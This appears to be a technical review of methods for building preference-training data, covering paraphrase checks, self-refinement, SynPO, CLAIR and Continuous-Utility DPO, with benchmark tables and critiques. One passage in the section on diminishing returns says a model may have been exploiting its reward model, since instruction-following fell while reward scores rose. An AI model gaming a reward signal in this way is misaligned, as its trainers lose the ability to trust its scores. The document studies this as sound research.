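A paraphrase is easier to check than a middle response because it only has to keep its original's place in the ranking, while a middle response has to beat one neighbour and lose to the other. Asking a judge whether the paraphrase and the original tie is a poor test, because a judge with strong position bias also produces a tie when the order is swapped. A better test is to compare the paraphrase with the other response in the pair and see whether the old label still holds. Rewrites that change quality need this kind of check too, since Xu and colleagues found wrong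 labels even among pairs that a judge model had validated.

A trainer can find out what the reward model gets wrong by scoring several faithful paraphrases of one response, along with a version that corrects a factual error. If the paraphrases' scores vary by a full point while correcting the Eiffel Tower's date adds only half a point, the model is too sensitive to wording, and training on paraphrases or ties addresses that directly. Such a model also can't reliably confirm that an intermediate response is intermediate in quality. If the paraphrases score alike but correcting the year barely changes the score, more rewording won't help, and the model needs training pairs that differ only in the year.

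## Self-refinement as the alternative

In self-refinement, a model criticises and rewrites its own response to improve it, without seeing a known better one, whereas paraphrasing is meant to keep the response's quality the same. Suppose a model answers the Eiffel Tower question with "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1899." The trainer prompts the model to say what is wrong with this answer, and it replies that the tower opened for the World's Fair of 1889. The trainer then prompts it for a rewrite, and it corrects the year. The trainer can repeat these two steps until the model finds nothing more to fix or has completed a set number of rounds.

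Each round of self-refinement produces a draft. Pairing the first draft with the last gives one preference pair, and pairing neighbouring drafts gives a chain whose inner drafts are middle responses. In an edited chain, the middle responses are by design worse than the dataset's preferred response, whereas a self-refined response can be better than it. Most of UltraFeedback's preferred responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so one or two rounds of refinement by Llama might well produce better ones.

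The drawback is that the model has to detect its own faults. An editor given a preferred response containing "1889" only has to copy the year, but a model that has learned the wrong date for the tower, 1899, will approve its answer on rereading, or polish the style and leave the year unchanged.

### Whether models find their own faults

The best-known version of the loop is Self-Refine, from 2023. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reprints some of its results. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first attempts. The gains on reasoning tasks were modest, which the paper attributes to the models' limited ability to spot errors.

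*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested finding a fault separately from fixing it. The benchmark has 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, including law and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and each of 34 models had five turns. Without being told what was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and gained only 1.8 points over the five turns, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When each new prompt listed the criteria that the last answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points to reach 98.4%.

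Some of that contrast comes from the design, because the feedback consisted of the marking criteria and could reveal what the answer had to contain. But an editor that sees the preferred response has much the same advantage. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and the result varied with the task. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected itself well on competition maths, where it already solved many of the problems, but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench.

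The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, especially in small models, and that criticising itself doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. Training a separate critic helps. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), responses from two small Llama models kept improving over three rounds with such a critic, while the baselines gained little after the second round.

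*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that adding an explicit critique step helped most with the weaker model. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 55.6% to 58.0%. Both figures are for refinement, without and with the critique, so the result doesn't conflict with the survey.

The same paper counts how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Preference training needs both counts. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and refinement repairs 10% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. Four answers improve, three get worse, and accuracy rises to 61%. If the trainer labels every rewrite as preferred, three of the seven pairs in which correctness changed are mislabeled. In the other 93, the two drafts are both right or both wrong, so the model may learn little from many of those pairs except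 the style of a rewrite. A small net gain therefore suggests that the pairs are poor training data, and some filter on the drafts is essential.

### SynPO: a trained improver and a filter

SynPO replaces the written critique with a model trained to improve responses. In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) took 18,000 prompts from UltraFeedback with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. They had the initial model answer the same prompts, then fine-tuned a copy of it, the response improver, to take those answers as input and produce GPT-4 Turbo's. Another copy wrote new prompts from three random keywords each, and the improver rewrote the current model's answers to them.

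A scoring model filtered the results, keeping a pair only if the improved response scored higher by a set margin. The Mistral-7B runs used PairRM, a small scorer with 0.4 billion parameters, and a margin of 0.20. The Llama-3-8B runs used the larger ArmoRM, which has a different scale, and a margin of 0.02. Another rule removed texts that were more than half repetition. Each iteration added 10,000 pairs to the dataset and retrained the initial model with the SimPO loss.

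The dispreferred response in each pair comes from the initial model. From the second iteration on, every prompt therefore has three responses of presumably rising quality: the initial model's answer, the current model's draft, and the improver's rewrite of that draft. The draft could serve as an intermediate response, but SynPO uses it only as input to the improver.

The table gives win rates, length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2. "Self-Rewarding" is an earlier method in which the model judges its own responses.

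| Training | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting model) | 6.6% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| UltraFeedback pairs | 21.5% | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Best and worst of five samples, four iterations | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.4% |
| Self-Rewarding, four iterations | 26.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| SynPO, one iteration | 13.3% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
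| SynPO, two iterations | 25.7% | 23.4% | 24.6% |
| SynPO, three iterations | 31.7% | 28.6% | 32.5% |
| SynPO, four iterations | 34.0% | 32.1% | 31.4% |

Performance rises over the four iterations, but so does the amount of data, so the gain may not come from repeated refinement alone. In a separate test, a single iteration on 20,000 prompts brought Llama to 24.3%, slightly more than two iterations of 10,000 pairs each. At least up to that amount of data, a bigger first batch seems to work as well as a second iteration.

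SynPO also depends on its teacher more than the term "self-boosting" suggests. Fine-tuning Llama on the 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers gave 20.1%, nearly twice the result of SynPO's first iteration. Adding preference training on the same answers gave 24.6%, which SynPO did not pass until its third iteration. GPT-4 Turbo also judges both benchmarks, so an improver that learns to write like it may benefit from the kind of bias that Li and colleagues measured, in which a judge favours models trained on its answers.

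Dong and colleagues concede that the improver learns to paraphrase as well as to improve. Each training example matches the model's answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote independently, rather than with an edited version, so the improver learns to replace the whole text even where nothing was wrong. The team kept only examples in which GPT-4 Turbo's answer scored clearly higher than the model's, but they call some paraphrasing inevitable without a stronger model to write small corrections. The resulting preference pairs are therefore likely to contain many irrelevant differences, which minimal editing is meant to avoid.

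Some abilities declined. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 34.7% before SynPO to 25.3% after three iterations, then rose to 31.1% after four. Llama's rose from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the filters, since PairRM is much smaller than ArmoRM and probably let more wrong answers through.

The answers probably also got longer. The improver's prompt asks for "comprehensive detail", and Mistral's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from below its length-controlled rate (3.6% against 6.6%) to above it (36.4% against 34.0%), as expected if the answers were longer.

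### CLAIR: revision by a teacher

To build CLAIR, a dataset of minimal revisions, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher correcting a student's answer. GPT-4 Turbo first reasons about what to change, then writes the corrected answer, copying every part that needs no correction. This follows the same steps as self-refinement, but a different and better model does the critique and revision, so the student doesn't need to find its own errors.

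The team started with 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They discarded malformed replies and revisions that changed the length too much, which left 29,000 pairs. For comparison, they built three other datasets from the same prompts. The table shows how similar the two responses in a pair are, measured by Jaccard overlap of tokens and Levenshtein distance in characters. It also shows the largest gain in points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, using the loss that worked best for each dataset.

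| Dataset | Jaccard overlap | Edit distance | Gain, first version | Gain, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.1% | 1,108 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Two Llama answers, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 39.1% | 1,258 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Two answers by other models, from UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 1,203 | 2.70 | 4.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over Llama's | 24.4% | 1,607 | 2.45 | 5.05 |

The numbers are less impressive than D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' claim that CLAIR has the best contrast "by a wide margin". Two separate answers from Llama overlap almost as much as an answer and its revision do. The average revision is also over a thousand characters away from its original, only 8% less than the distance between answers by unrelated models. The distances aren't adjusted for length, though, so longer answers in CLAIR could hide a bigger difference. GPT-4 Turbo evidently rewrote much more than the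 instruction to copy would suggest.

CLAIR's lead over judged pairs of Llama's own answers is 3.0 points on the first version of the test and 0.6 on the second. The lead also depends on the loss function. On the first version, plain DPO gained 4.00 points with the judged pairs but very little with CLAIR. On AlpacaEval 2, the judged pairs gained up to 7.6 points, compared with 5.1 for CLAIR. About half of CLAIR's gain on the first version came from trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

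DPO on CLAIR made the model's answers 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 for the judged pairs. With APO-zero, the loss that worked best for both datasets on the first version, the increases were similar, at 520 characters for CLAIR and 484 for the judged pairs.

The answers GPT-4 Turbo writes from scratch control for having a teacher, but there is no control for self-refinement. Having Llama revise its own answers with the same prompt would show how much of the gain depends on the teacher.

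### Continuous-Utility DPO: up to five rounds

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, have the model repair its own work. They prompted a model to solve each of 450 hard maths problems in eight ways, such as working backwards or checking every step. A judge model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored the 3,600 solutions for correctness, efficiency and coherence and combined the scores into a "utility" between 0 and 1. A solution with sound reasoning and one arithmetic slip gets about 0.5, and a hopeless one about 0.2.

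Solutions with a utility below 0.4 go back to the same model with a request to fix local mistakes and keep the approach. This repeats until the utility reaches 0.6, for up to five rounds. The method keeps a new draft only if it scores higher than the last. Almost 88% of attempts succeeded within three rounds. Mohsin and colleagues describe the rise in utility from draft to draft as an empirical finding, but the rule for keeping drafts guarantees it. With a noisy judge, five rounds also give a bad solution several chances to get a lucky score.

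Training has two phases. The first uses 3,150 pairs, each with the best of the eight approaches as the preferred option and one of the others as the rejected option. The second uses 2,680 pairs of solutions that take the same approach, usually a refined draft and its original.

The paper doesn't report how many of the second-phase pairs contain an intermediate draft, but its numbers imply that many do. An original scoring below 0.4 and a final draft scoring at least 0.6 are more than 0.2 apart, yet a quarter of the pairs have a gap below 0.15, so each of those must include a draft that scored below 0.6. The method also refines only about 40% of the solutions, or 1,440, so pairing each original with its final draft would give at most 1,440 pairs. The other 1,240 or more presumably use intermediate drafts. If so, this is one of the few methods that train on intermediate responses from self-refinement.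 The paper includes no run without them, so their effect is unknown.

An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 64.2% to 69.8% on DeepMath, from 42.1% to 48.7% on HARDMath2 and from 38.5% to 44.2% on ProofNet. On DeepMath, the first phase brought it to 66.1%, so the refined drafts account for 3.7 of the 5.6 points. Those 3.7 points amount to five or six problems in a test set of 150, averaged over three runs. On U-MATH, a much harder benchmark that wasn't part of training, four of the seven models got slightly worse, by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that local repairs don't help with problems that need a new idea, but the drops are too small to prove this.

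The scores affect which pairs the method trains on, but the loss is ordinary DPO. A theorem in the paper states that training makes each implicit reward gap equal to the utility gap. The theorem assumes that the worse solution sometimes wins, as under Bradley-Terry. With utilities between 0 and 1, the worse solution would have to win at least 27% of the time. But the second-phase pairs always prefer the higher-scoring solution, so nothing in the loss stops the reward gap from growing past the utility gap. Mohsin and colleagues do report that the learned rewards rise almost linearly with utility.

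### Why later rounds add less

Later rounds of training on better responses can add little improvement, even when finding faults isn't the obstacle. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* describes a test that used no critique. A fine-tuned Llama model wrote 16 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model compared these with the original preferred response and chose the best as the new preferred response. After DPO on the new pairs, the trained model wrote another 16 responses per prompt for a second round.

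The first-round model beat a model trained on the original pairs 52.7% of the time, and the second-round model beat the first-round model 52.1% of the time. The second-round model beat the original-data model 58.6% of the time, more than two such small gains would suggest. The same type of reward model selected the training data and scored the best of eight responses from each model in these comparisons, so any bias should favour the method.

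Other abilities declined in the second round. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, dropped from 76.2% to 68.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 80.8% to 77.0%. The paper reports no consistent sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. But instruction-following fell while reward scores rose, which is what such exploitation would look like, and the drop deserved more attention. The new responses were still of some use, since the second-round model won 54.1% of comparisons against a model trained for two rounds on the original pairs.

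A simplified model in the same paper shows why returns might diminish. There, a response is a single number, and the trained model has a weight vector $w$ that should reach a target $w^*$. If every round uses fresh responses and perfect training, the weights after $t$ rounds satisfy

$$w_t-w^*=\frac{\beta}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2}\,(w_0-w^*),$$

where $w_0$ is the starting point, $\sigma_0$ is the initial spread of the model's responses and $\beta$ is the usual DPO setting. With $\beta=2\sigma_0^2$, the remaining error is a half after one round, a third after two and a quarter after three. The first round therefore removes three times as much error as the second.

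Choosing the best of several samples also becomes less useful as the model approaches the target. It increases the Fisher information in each pair when the model is far away, but when the model is close, the information is at most three quarters of what two ordinary samples give. Real language models are far more complicated, but the same could happen to refined drafts, which become more alike as there is less to fix.

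### What each method costs and where it stops

The table compares these methods with editing a dispreferred response towards the preferred one. It shows how many texts models must generate for each prompt, excluding scoring. For editing, the original pair already exists.

| Method | Texts generated | Need for a stronger model | Limit on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited middle response | 1 | Usually, as the editor | The preferred response |
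| CLAIR | 2 | For every revision | What the teacher can correct |
| SynPO | 4, including the prompt | For 18,000 seed answers | Roughly the seed answers |
| Continuous-Utility DPO | Up to 6 per solution | None | What the model can repair and the judge can recognise |
| Plain self-refinement, five rounds | 11 | None | The faults that the model can find |

Plain self-refinement takes a lot of compute because each round needs a critique and a rewrite. But if the model being trained is small, eleven calls to it may take less compute than one call to a much larger editor. SynPO needs additional compute to train a new improver in every iteration. An edited middle response also needs checking, and four verdicts from a judge can easily take more compute than the edit itself.

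Self-refined text may not be fully on-policy, even though the model in training wrote it. The model had a draft and a critique in the prompt, and the rewrite may be much less likely when the prompt contains only the user's question. None of these studies measured this for self-written revisions. For CLAIR, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's revisions had a low likelihood under Llama, while Llama's own answers had a high one. Even after training, the revisions remained less likely than the answers they corrected. Starting from the model's own text evidently doesn't make a revision likely under that model when the editor changes a thousand characters.

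Self-refinement gives less control than editing over what changes, but it makes the size of the gap between two responses easier to choose. An editor can follow an instruction to fix only the year, whereas in self-refinement the model's own critique determines what is fixed. Five rounds leave up to six drafts, and a trainer who has scored them all can choose two that are as far apart in score as required. This works only if the scores are reliable, and reward models and judges make the most mistakes on the small differences between successive drafts. In SynPO, the gap probably widens with each iteration, because the preferred responses improve while the dispreferred ones always come from the initial model.

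The two approaches can also be combined, though none of these studies tried it. If a model refines the preferred response of an existing pair into a better one, the original preferred response becomes the middle of three. An annotator or judge has already ranked it above the dispreferred response, so only its comparison with the refined response needs checking.
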